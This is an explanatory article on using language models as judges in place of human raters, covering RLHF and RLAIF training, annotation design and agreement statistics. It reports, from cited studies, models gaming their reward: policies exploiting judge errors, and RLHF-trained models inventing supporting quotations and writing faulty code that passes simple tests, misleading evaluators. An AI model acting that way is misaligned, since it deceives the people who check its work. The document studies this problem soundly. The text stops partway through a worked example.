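# Measuring AI feedback against human judgement: agreement rates, reported gains and independent evidence

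## What AI feedback is and what is claimed for it

AI feedback is a verdict, score or critique that a language model gives on a model's output, where developers would otherwise ask a person. Developers use it to compare finished models and as a training signal for new ones. The language model that gives the verdict is called an AI judge.

AI feedback is attractive mostly because it is cheap. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one human preference judgement at a dollar or more and one from a leading AI model at less than a cent. Developers usually assess whether AI judgements can replace human ones by measuring either how often the AI judge agrees with people or how much a model improves after training on the judge's output. Interpreting either measure requires knowing where in training the judgements are used.

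### How labels become a trained model

A language model starts with pre-training on a very large body of text. This teaches it to continue a passage, which is a different skill from answering a question. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pre-trained. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses.

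SFT needs somebody to write a good response, and many prompts have no single right one. A program can check an answer to "Who is the president?" against a key, but no key exists for a poem about an optimistic goldfish (also Lambert's example), a summary, a piece of advice or a tactful refusal. For these, developers turned to human judgement, since the systems are meant for people. They could collect it by asking people to compare two candidate answers, which people often find much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

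The standard unit became the preference label, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. The label only compares the responses, so if both are wrong, it still marks one as better.

A pile of labels covers only the pairs that raters compared, while training needs a score for any response the model might write. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

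P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a lead of two points gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

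The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, now called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts far from the SFT model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy can raise its scores without getting better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes what may be a mild case of this. The trained summarizers tended to end their summaries with stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to anyone.

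The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the preference labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge does. The later steps can be the same in both. Some variants drop a step, such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the preference labels and needs no separate reward model.

### Four forms of AI feedback

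The pairwise choice is the closest substitute for a human label. Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, a text with two candidate summaries and asked it to choose "1" or "2". They recorded the probability the model assigned to each digit, not just the winner, so a label could be 0.6 against 0.4. They did this twice per pair, swapping the order of the summaries the second time, and averaged the results.

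A numerical score rates one response at a time. In another experiment, the researchers had the judge rate each response from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, then rescaled the result and used it as the reward without a separate reward model.

For a rubric verdict, the judge marks each criterion on a list, often written for one particular prompt, as met or not met. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The response must name exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and later criteria cover softer principles such as engaging language. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula: the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of all the positive weights. A response that meets criteria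 weighted 5 and 2 and misses one weighted 3 gets 0.7.

One way to use a written critique in training is to have the model revise its response and then fine-tune on the revision. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used a more targeted method for its Composer 2.5 model. By Lambert's account, a judge model checked the work of the model being trained for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then trained on the corrected work.

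Judges often produce a critique and a verdict together, and the order matters. Zhang and colleagues trained small policies with the critique placed before the verdict, placed after it, or left out. Putting it after the verdict gave the highest average test score in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a mistaken verdict, though they did not test this explanation directly.

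### Origin and present use

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) named RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without using human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model criticized and revised its own responses to provocative prompts, guided by a short list of written principles (the "constitution"), and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, an AI judge chose the less harmful of two responses according to a principle drawn at random. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets, so people still supplied over two fifths of the preference labels.

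Lambert describes RLAIF as now a default method in post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Anthropic still trains with a constitution, and NVIDIA mixes human preference data with feedback from language models. The larger change since late 2024 is the spread of rubrics. Reinforcement learning had worked well in domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and developers wanted to extend it to prompts where no such check is possible. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes AI judges in this role as proxy reward models. The role is more demanding than that of Bai and colleagues' judge, which labelled a dataset once. A judge that supplies the reward directly scores new responses throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

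Companies still use human labels and treat them as a serious competitive advantage, Lambert reports, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, but bias is the right concern. Noise tends to average out over many labels, whereas the policy will learn a judge's consistent bias.

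### Three meanings of "good feedback"

When a developer reports that AI feedback is as good as human feedback, the statement can mean any of these:

1. **Label agreement.** The judge's labels match the labels that people gave to the same pairs.
2. **Reward-model accuracy.** A reward model trained on the judge's labels gives the higher score to the response people chose, on pairs kept out of its training.
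3. **Policy preference.** People who compare outputs prefer the policy trained on that feedback to some other model.

These are three separate facts, as results from Lee and colleagues show. They measured all three for two summarizers that were trained the same way except for the instructions to the AI judge. The short instructions asked only which summary was better. The detailed ones defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and told the judge to reason in writing before choosing.

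| | Short instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward-model accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Share of comparisons in which people preferred the policy | 41% | 59% |

The detailed instructions produced labels closer to people's, but the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate. People still preferred the policy trained with that reward model, so a developer who chose between the systems by reward-model accuracy would have picked the policy people liked less.

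The experiment covered only one task and two policies, and the researchers call it limited. They measured label agreement on pairs where the human rater had been confident, but reward-model accuracy on a separate held-out set, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable. Length accounts for part of the 59%, which falls to 55% after a statistical correction. The results show that one row can't be inferred from another, but they don't support a general rule that accurate reward models make bad policies.

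Agreement rates can be a poor guide to the quality of a reward model, because the model generalizes from its labels, mistakes included. If two judges each mislabel 15% of pairs, one at random and the other always in favour of confident-sounding answers, their agreement rates are identical, but a reward model can learn the second judge's bias. The reward model's accuracy can in turn be a poor guide to the quality of the policy, because researchers measure it on existing responses, while training moves the policy towards new responses that score well. Lee and colleagues describe the reward model as going "stale" as this happens. In their main comparison of RLAIF with RLHF, human labels gave the more accurate reward models, but people liked the resulting summarizers equally.

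Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with rubrics. With GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, but policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is that true-or-false verdicts give many responses the same reward. In their training method, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in reward among them, so it learns nothing from a prompt when all eight tie. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore be more useful if it separates the responses.

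That result involves no human judgement, however. A majority vote of three stronger models supplied the reference labels, and one of the three also graded the finished policies. Several of the differences are also smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The study is decent evidence that a more accurate judge is not necessarily more useful in training, but it doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

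### An example claim: 85% and 60%

Suppose a developer announces that its AI judge "agrees with people 85% of the time" and that a model trained on the judge's labels "wins 60% of comparisons". Both figures sound good, and real announcements contain similar ones.

The 85% figure is a claim about label agreement. If the judge was choosing between two responses, random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the judge was 35 points above chance (statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement). The 60% figure is a claim about policy preference only if people compared the responses. If the developer used the same judge for that comparison, the figure shows that training on the judge's labels produced responses the judge favours, which is close to what the training was for. The announcement gives no information about the reward model, if there was one.

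A 60% win rate also means that the new model lost 40% of its comparisons, assuming no ties. That would be a striking result against a strong model trained on human labels, but it might be a modest return on an expensive training run if the opponent was the SFT model it started from. The 85% figure also depends on context, including who the people were, which pairs they saw and what the developer did when they disagreed with one another.

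## Collecting the human judgements

A developer can raise an agreement rate by changing either the judge's labels or the human labels. New pairs, new annotators or a new rule for settling disputes can each move the rate by ten points without any change to the judge. Developers often have honest reasons for these choices, so it helps to know whether each one raises or lowers the rate.

### Which prompts and which pairs

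Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of pairs in which one response is plainly better, and on 65% of close pairs. Its overall agreement rate is then 85% on a set where two thirds of the pairs are clear, and 75% on a set where one third are.

When one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, the better response is mostly clear. Two responses from the same model are more often close in quality. A judge usually labels this second kind of pair in training, because both responses come from the policy or the SFT model it started from. An agreement rate measured on strong-against-weak pairs therefore overstates how well the judge will do in training.

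Some pairs are so easy that they belong in the set only as a check on the annotators. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, slipped in responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, which was good evidence that they were paying attention. Including such pairs when scoring a judge would raise the agreement rate and reveal almost nothing about the judge. A set can also be made artificially hard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cut multiple-choice reading questions down to the right answer and the most popular wrong one, which suited their purpose but would give a poor estimate of agreement in ordinary use.

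The safest sample is random, with prompts from the intended use and responses from the models that the judge will score. The developer should also hold this sample back while writing the judge's instructions, because rewording them until agreement rises partly fits them to the quirks of the sample.

### Who labels them

Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific, are a cheap source of labels, but they miss things that take effort to check. Hosking and colleagues had crowd workers mark factual errors in model responses, then marked a subset of 300 examples themselves. The crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses, while the researchers reported them in 20.3%.

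Because of that gap, a useless judge can agree with the crowd workers more often than a good one does. A judge that always answers "no factual error" would agree with the crowd workers about 96% of the time and with the researchers about 80% of the time. A judge that caught every error the researchers caught would disagree with the crowd workers on at least 16% of responses. Percent agreement is especially misleading when one label is rare, but no statistic can make up for labels that miss most of the errors.

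Trained annotators who work from a written guide tend to agree with one another more, because the guide settles cases on which people would otherwise differ. An AI judge given the same guide also tends to agree with them more. The higher rate is real, but it measures how well the judge applies the guide, and users may not share the priorities in it.

Experts are worth paying for when nobody else can tell whether a response is right, as with medical advice or a program with a rare bug. Replacing crowd workers with experts raises the agreement rate if the AI judge knows the subject and the crowd workers were guessing, and lowers it if the experts catch mistakes that the judge misses.

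### What the annotators see

Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote a response, since they may rate the company instead of the text. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own, because people tend to shift towards an answer they have already seen, which raises the agreement rate.

The developer should randomise the left-right order of the responses for each annotator, and separately for the judge. If people and the judge both favour the response on the left and see the same order, they will agree on some pairs only because of position. The developer should also shuffle the order of the items, so that labels from tired annotators don't fall mostly on one model. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, include exhaustion among the conditions that shape an annotator's feedback.

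Earlier questions can change later answers. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from two groups, one that had just checked the responses for a list of errors and one that had never seen the list. In almost every case, the first group's scores tracked the listed errors more closely. An AI judge given the same list would probably agree better with the first group, although the second group is closer to a user who simply reads an answer.

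### Ties and the number of labels

If annotators must pick a winner, they effectively choose at random between responses they consider equal, and on average no judge will match more than half of those choices. A tie option removes these random choices but adds a third answer on which people and the judge can disagree, so the agreement rate often falls. The option also changes the coefficients that correct for chance agreement. If a developer then discards every tied pair, only the clear ones remain and the rate rises again. Discarding pairs on which annotators felt unsure has the same effect.

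The number of labels per pair can substantially change the measured agreement rate. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A on every pair in a set, and a judge always picks A. The judge scores 80% against one annotator per pair, about 90% against the majority of three independent annotators, and about 94% against the majority of five. The score rises only because the majority vote removes much of the dissent from the reference labels.

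The number of labels a developer needs per response depends on the question. When Hosking and colleagues collected repeated annotations, an agreement coefficient was 0.94 for whether a response was a refusal and 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error. One or two labels may be enough for refusals. Extra labels help with factual errors only if the annotators make different mistakes, because five annotators who all believe the same confidently worded false statement will still produce a wrong majority.

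### Three ways to treat disagreement

If ten people compare two responses and six prefer A, a majority vote records A, just as it would if all ten had preferred it. This method is easy to use, gives a label that anyone can understand, and works well when most disagreement comes from mistakes. On a matter of taste, however, it discards the four dissenting judgements, and an AI judge that prefers B is penalised as much as it would be if the vote had been unanimous.

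In adjudication, a senior annotator or a discussion among the annotators settles the disputed items. This suits questions with a correct answer. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the answers to the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, which makes those labels far better than a hurried majority vote. But on a question of taste, adjudication replaces a six-to-four split with one person's opinion. It can raise or lower the agreement rate, and it is worthless as a test of the AI judge if the adjudicator consults that judge.

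The developer can also keep the whole distribution, 60% for A and 40% for B, and compare it with the judge's own probabilities. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.6 then scores better than one that gives 0.99, whereas a comparison with the majority vote would score them the same. The AI judge in Lee and colleagues' summarization work produced graded labels of this kind. This method needs more annotators per pair, since three people can only produce shares of zero, a third, two thirds or one. The result is also a distance between distributions, which can't be compared directly with another developer's "85% agreement".

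It is best to store the full distribution of judgements for preferences, because a developer can compute a majority from it later, but adjudication is usually worth the money for questions of fact.

### When several labels are defensible

Even the full distribution of ratings can mislead, because two people who tick the same box may hold different views. One may think that only "toxic" fits a comment, while another may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable but pick "toxic" because the form allows only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem under the name rating indeterminacy. More than one rating can be correct when an item or a criterion is ambiguous, or when people have principled disagreements. For example, how helpful a long answer is may depend on how much the reader wanted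 to know.

They compare forced choice with a response set, in which the annotator ticks every option that seems reasonable. Their model of a forced-choice label is

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that people would give if they were careful, E adds lapses of attention, and F describes how people choose one option from a set when forced to. O is the distribution of forced choices that the developer sees. Infinitely many versions of θ can produce the same O, so the developer can't tell from forced choices alone what people find acceptable.

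Suppose 30% of people label a comment "toxic" and 70% label it "not toxic" when they must pick one. If those 70% all reject "toxic" outright, then 30% of people accept the label. If half of them would also have ticked "toxic" when allowed to choose both, 65% accept it. A company that removes any comment which at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced-choice data are identical.

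Forced choices can also produce a wrong ranking of judges. Suppose everyone finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for an item but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A also finds both reasonable but picks "toxic" when forced. Judge B accepts only "not toxic". On forced choices, B matches the human label and A doesn't, even though A accepts the same labels as the people do.

To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as fluency, relevance and factual consistency. They asked commercial language models for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. For each of many agreement measures, they picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it decided which outputs to filter and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a given property, such as a win rate. The final version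 of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tests nine models. In it, judges selected by standard validation on forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

In the preprint's example on the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Choosing a judge by that measure would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. Such reversals don't always occur. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a standard coefficient and the practical test both ranked the same judge first.

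One large gap in the experiment is that the researchers had only forced choices from people, so they simulated the response sets. They assumed some chance that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the AI judges. That range was wide (0.1 to 0.53 for fluency), and nobody knows where people fall in it. They also scored the two practical jobs on response sets, which favours measures built on response sets. The 31% is best read as a worst case. The mechanism is hard to dispute, however, and the remedy takes little extra work. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option, or response sets where that isn't possible. For a developer who already has many forced choices, they found that collecting both kinds of answer on just 100 items did almost as well as having response sets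 throughout.

### Why preference is an imperfect criterion

So far the aim has been to record people's preferences accurately. But people can prefer the worse response, most often because its faults take time to find.

Hosking and colleagues told crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 for checking a pair of responses against the list of errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time a person will notice a refusal but may not verify a date. The overall quality scores are consistent with this. The researchers estimated that refusals lowered the scores most, and that factual errors and misstatements of the prompt had much smaller effects.

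They then tested whether tone affects what people notice. They told five models, all from 2023 or earlier, to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, or gave them no instruction about tone. The annotators never saw these instructions. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
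| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where crowd workers found the fewest. Crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious text, but less than a tenth as many in assertive text. The exact ratios are unreliable because the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing and labelled a fairly small sample. It is harder to attribute the reversed ranking to those weaknesses.

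Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. This doesn't show that people reward a confident tone, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues suspected that RLHF makes models more assertive, but could only compare models from different companies and called for a study that started from equivalent models.

Wen and colleagues came closer to that a year later. They tested the same models before and after RLHF, but measured how convincing the answers were, not how assertive. Their models had seven billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer, and another wrote programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences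 from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, which imitated how their evaluators had checked code in a pilot.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

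After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the setup, but the answers were barely more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena one. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting quotations, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

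When human evaluators are often wrong, agreement with them is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after, which is worse than chance. A judge that was always right would have agreed with them 57.1% of the time before training and 41.5% after, while a judge misled by the same answers would have scored much higher.

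Three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, and people with more time would surely have done better. But many preference labels, probably including Chatbot Arena's votes, come from people in a hurry. The percentages are not a reliable guide to current models, which make fewer mistakes on tasks like these. The remaining mistakes may well take longer to find, so it isn't clear whether the problem has shrunk or grown.

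For tasks with a right answer, studies should ask people to judge correctness separately from preference, give them enough time and the right tools to check the answers, and report how often the AI judge agrees with each type of judgement.

### Annotators who use chatbots, and annotators unlike the users

Labelling is paid by the task and often tedious, so some people may have a chatbot do it for them. Suppose people agree with an AI judge on 75% of pairs, a chatbot agrees with it on 95%, and a fifth of the "human" labels secretly come from the chatbot. The measured human agreement rate would be 79%, four points too high, because it partly reflects one language model agreeing with another.

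The usual quality checks don't catch annotators who use chatbots. A misplaced response exposes somebody who isn't reading, but a chatbot will spot it easily. A bonus for correct answers rewards asking a chatbot as much as careful work. Even honest annotators can pick up a model's opinion, because the advice to look facts up on Google, sensible in 2023, now often leads to an AI-written summary at the top of the results. Supervised sessions are the most reliable defence. Failing that, a developer can log the time spent, block copying, and plant items that popular chatbots, but not people, are known to get wrong.

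The other threat is a pool of annotators who differ from the eventual users. Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records, and Wen and colleagues' readers were also native speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Both pools were reasonable for the experiments, but neither would show how well a judge serves people writing in their second language or recognizes an insult in another country. Similar annotators tend to agree with each other, and a developer who tunes a judge to them will report a high agreement rate that may not hold for anyone else. A developer who records who the annotators were can at least report agreement for each group.

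### A usable reference set

A reference set that can support a claim about an AI judge would meet these conditions:

- The prompts are a random sample from the intended use, and the responses come from the models that the judge will score. The developer kept these pairs aside while writing the judge's instructions, and reports deliberately hard or easy pairs separately.
- The annotators resemble the users where the question is one of taste, and have the expertise and the time to check where it is one of fact. The developer took active steps against chatbot use.
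- Annotators saw no model names and no AI verdicts, and the order of responses was random.
- The form had a clearly defined tie option or let annotators tick every defensible answer. If it forced a choice, about 100 items have both kinds of answer.
- Each pair has at least three independent labels, and the developer kept all of them, whatever rule produced the reference label.
- Correctness has its own label, separate from preference.
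- The developer states how many pairs they dropped, and why.

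## Choosing and computing an agreement measure

Once the human labels exist, the developer runs the AI judge on the same items and compares the two sets of labels. If the verdict is a plain yes or no, such as whether a response meets a rubric criterion, the comparison comes down to four counts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give this example with 100 responses:

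| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **People: met** | 40 | 10 |
| **People: not met** | 20 | 30 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, written p_o for "observed", is the share of items on which the two labels match. Here it is (40 + 30) / 100, or 0.70.

Some of those matches would have happened anyway. People chose "met" for 50% of the responses and the judge chose it for 60%. If both had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "met" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and on "not met" 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

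κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's other example, the criterion is rarely met. People marked it as met in 10 of 100 responses. The judge found five of these and raised no false alarms, so the counts, read across the table, are 5, 5, 0 and 90. Percent agreement is 0.95, but chance agreement is 0.86, so kappa is about 0.64. A judge that always answered "not met" would score 0.90 on percent agreement and 0 on kappa. The judge in the last section that never reports a factual error would also have a kappa of 0.

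When there are two labels and both raters use each of them half the time, p_e is 0.50 and κ = 2p_o − 1, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Preference labels without ties are usually close to this case, because a random left-right order makes "left" and "right" about equally common. Kappa then adds almost nothing to percent agreement, except to account for the 50% agreement expected by chance.

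### Five coefficients that are one number

Many evaluations also report a correlation, or several. Call the four counts a (both "met"), b (only people), c (only the judge) and d (neither). The phi coefficient is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

and comes to 0.408 for the first table. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that on yes-or-no labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient all equal phi, as long as each rater uses both labels at least once.

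Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. When every number is 0 or 1, its formula reduces to phi, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank before applying Pearson's formula. With only two values, all the zeros share one average rank and all the ones share another, so ranking only shifts and stretches the scale. That leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged, so Spearman's gives the same result.

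Kendall's tau-b counts the pairs of items on which both raters put the same item higher and the pairs on which they put opposite items higher. On yes-or-no labels, the raters put the same item higher only when one item comes from the "both met" cell and the other from the "neither" cell, so there are ad such pairs. They put opposite items higher in bc pairs. Tau-b divides the difference, ad − bc, by a square root that corrects for ties, which gives phi again. All five measures therefore have the same value on yes-or-no labels, so a paper that lists them all gives no more information than a paper that lists one.

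Kappa has the same ad − bc in its numerator as phi but a different denominator. It equals phi when the judge returns "met" as often as people do, and is otherwise closer to zero. In the first example, the judge returns "met" somewhat more often than people do, and kappa is 0.400 against phi's 0.408. In the second, it returns "met" half as often as people do, and the gap is wider, with kappa at 0.643 and phi at 0.688.

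Neither kappa nor phi shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Swapping the 10 and the 20 in the first table leaves both coefficients unchanged, but the judge's more common error changes from passing bad responses to rejecting good ones. A policy in training would learn different things from those two judges. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want developers to publish the four counts, which fit on one line and let a reader compute every measure.

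They also surveyed 24 papers on AI judges. Papers with graded scores tended to report several correlations together, and papers with yes-or-no or pairwise verdicts tended to report accuracy, win rates, F1 (a score that ignores the items both raters marked "not met") or kappa. Hardly any presented their handling of ties, refusals and unusable outputs as a deliberate choice. Their table lists no paper that reported duplicate correlations on raw yes-or-no verdicts, so the duplication looks more like a mistake that people who score rubrics could easily make than an established habit.

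### Scores and several raters

On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that gives 4 where people gave 5 is nearly right, but plain kappa counts it as wrong as a judge that gives 1. Weighted kappa sets a penalty for each size of disagreement:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights make the penalty for a disagreement proportional to the distance between the two scores, and quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of that distance. Suppose people give 30 responses a 1, 40 a 2 and 30 a 3. Two judges each give the same number of 1s, 2s and 3s as people do, and each matches people on 68 of the 100 responses. Judge A's errors are all off by one point, while judge B's are all off by two.

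| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 68% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 | −0.07 |

Both weightings are in current use. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weights for an ordered score, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses linear weights. The example shows how much the choice can change the result, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the developer names the weights.

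For scores that can take any value, researchers often report Pearson's correlation, which ignores a constant offset. A judge that gives every response two points more than people do has a perfect correlation with them. The offset doesn't affect how the responses rank, but it can push responses that people would fail above a pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation with people of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

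The "absolute agreement" form of the intraclass correlation coefficient falls when one rater is more generous than another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it to compare the average score of 12 graduate students with the average of six language models on 150 items. The coefficient was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on a 0–10 scale and 0.840 on a 0–100 scale. These differences are small for 150 items, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the 0–10 scale gave the highest agreement. The differences between tasks were much larger. The 0–5 figure of 0.853 pools tasks including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where agreement was 0.905, and MT-Bench, where it was 0.517.

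Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two raters or some labels are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the developer can choose penalties for disagreement that suit categories, ranks or numbers. On complete yes-or-no data it barely differs from Fleiss' kappa, another measure for several raters. Rao and Callison-Burch show that with 100 items, three raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60, alpha is 0.601.

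| What the judge returns | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Percent agreement, kappa and the four counts |
| Yes or no, with one answer rare | Balanced accuracy and the four counts |
| A or B in random order, no ties | Percent agreement |
| A, B or tie | Three-way kappa and the tie rate |
| A score on a short ordered scale | Weighted kappa, with the weights named |
| A score that can take any value | Intraclass correlation, or a rank correlation if only the order matters |
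| Any of these, with several raters or gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |

### When one label is rare

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, a well-known weakness that statisticians call the kappa paradox. If a judge correctly labels 90% of the responses that break a rule and 90% of those that don't, its percent agreement with the correct labels is 90% however common violations are. But its kappa is 0.80 if half the responses are violations, 0.43 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are.

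The low value should concern anyone who acts on individual flags, because when violations make up 1% of responses, only about one in twelve of the responses this judge flags is a real violation. But the judge is no worse at telling violations from other responses than it was at 50%, so a difference in kappa between two datasets may reflect the datasets rather than the judge. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, cite 0.60 as one common standard for strong agreement and note that many texts use 0.80. This judge can pass or fail either threshold depending on the proportion of violations.

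Liu and colleagues also supply a real case in which kappa gave the right warning. They asked small language models whether a medical answer told the patient to seek lab tests or a specialist, which almost none did. Two of the models agreed on 97.58% of the answers with a kappa of 0.000, and another two agreed on 96.24% with a kappa of 0.375. The agreement rates look interchangeable, but only the second pair agreed beyond chance on which answers were the exceptions. (These are comparisons between models, with no human labels.)

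However, a gap between percent agreement and kappa doesn't prove that labels are skewed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a dataset with 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to a dominant category. But with two categories, balanced labels would have given a kappa of 0.60 at the same agreement rate. The figures could only reflect a dominant category if there were three or more categories.

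Some researchers avoid the paradox by changing the estimate of chance agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports two such coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, for agreement between its annotators. With two categories, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, so it adds no information to percent agreement. Both coefficients can be high even when a judge gives every response the same label. In the example with ten "met" responses out of 100, the judge that always answers "not met" gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89.

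In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for using balanced accuracy instead when the judge rates one response at a time and the aim is to compare how often different models misbehave. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of true violations that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable responses that it passes. It doesn't depend on the share of responses that are violations, and a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

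Their main argument is a short derivation. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge reports

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

where TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is the share of acceptable responses flagged by mistake. If two models differ by Δx in their true rates, the reported difference is (TPR − FPR) · Δx. The factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With a J of 0.6, a real difference of ten points shows up as six.

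They illustrate it with two judges scored on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
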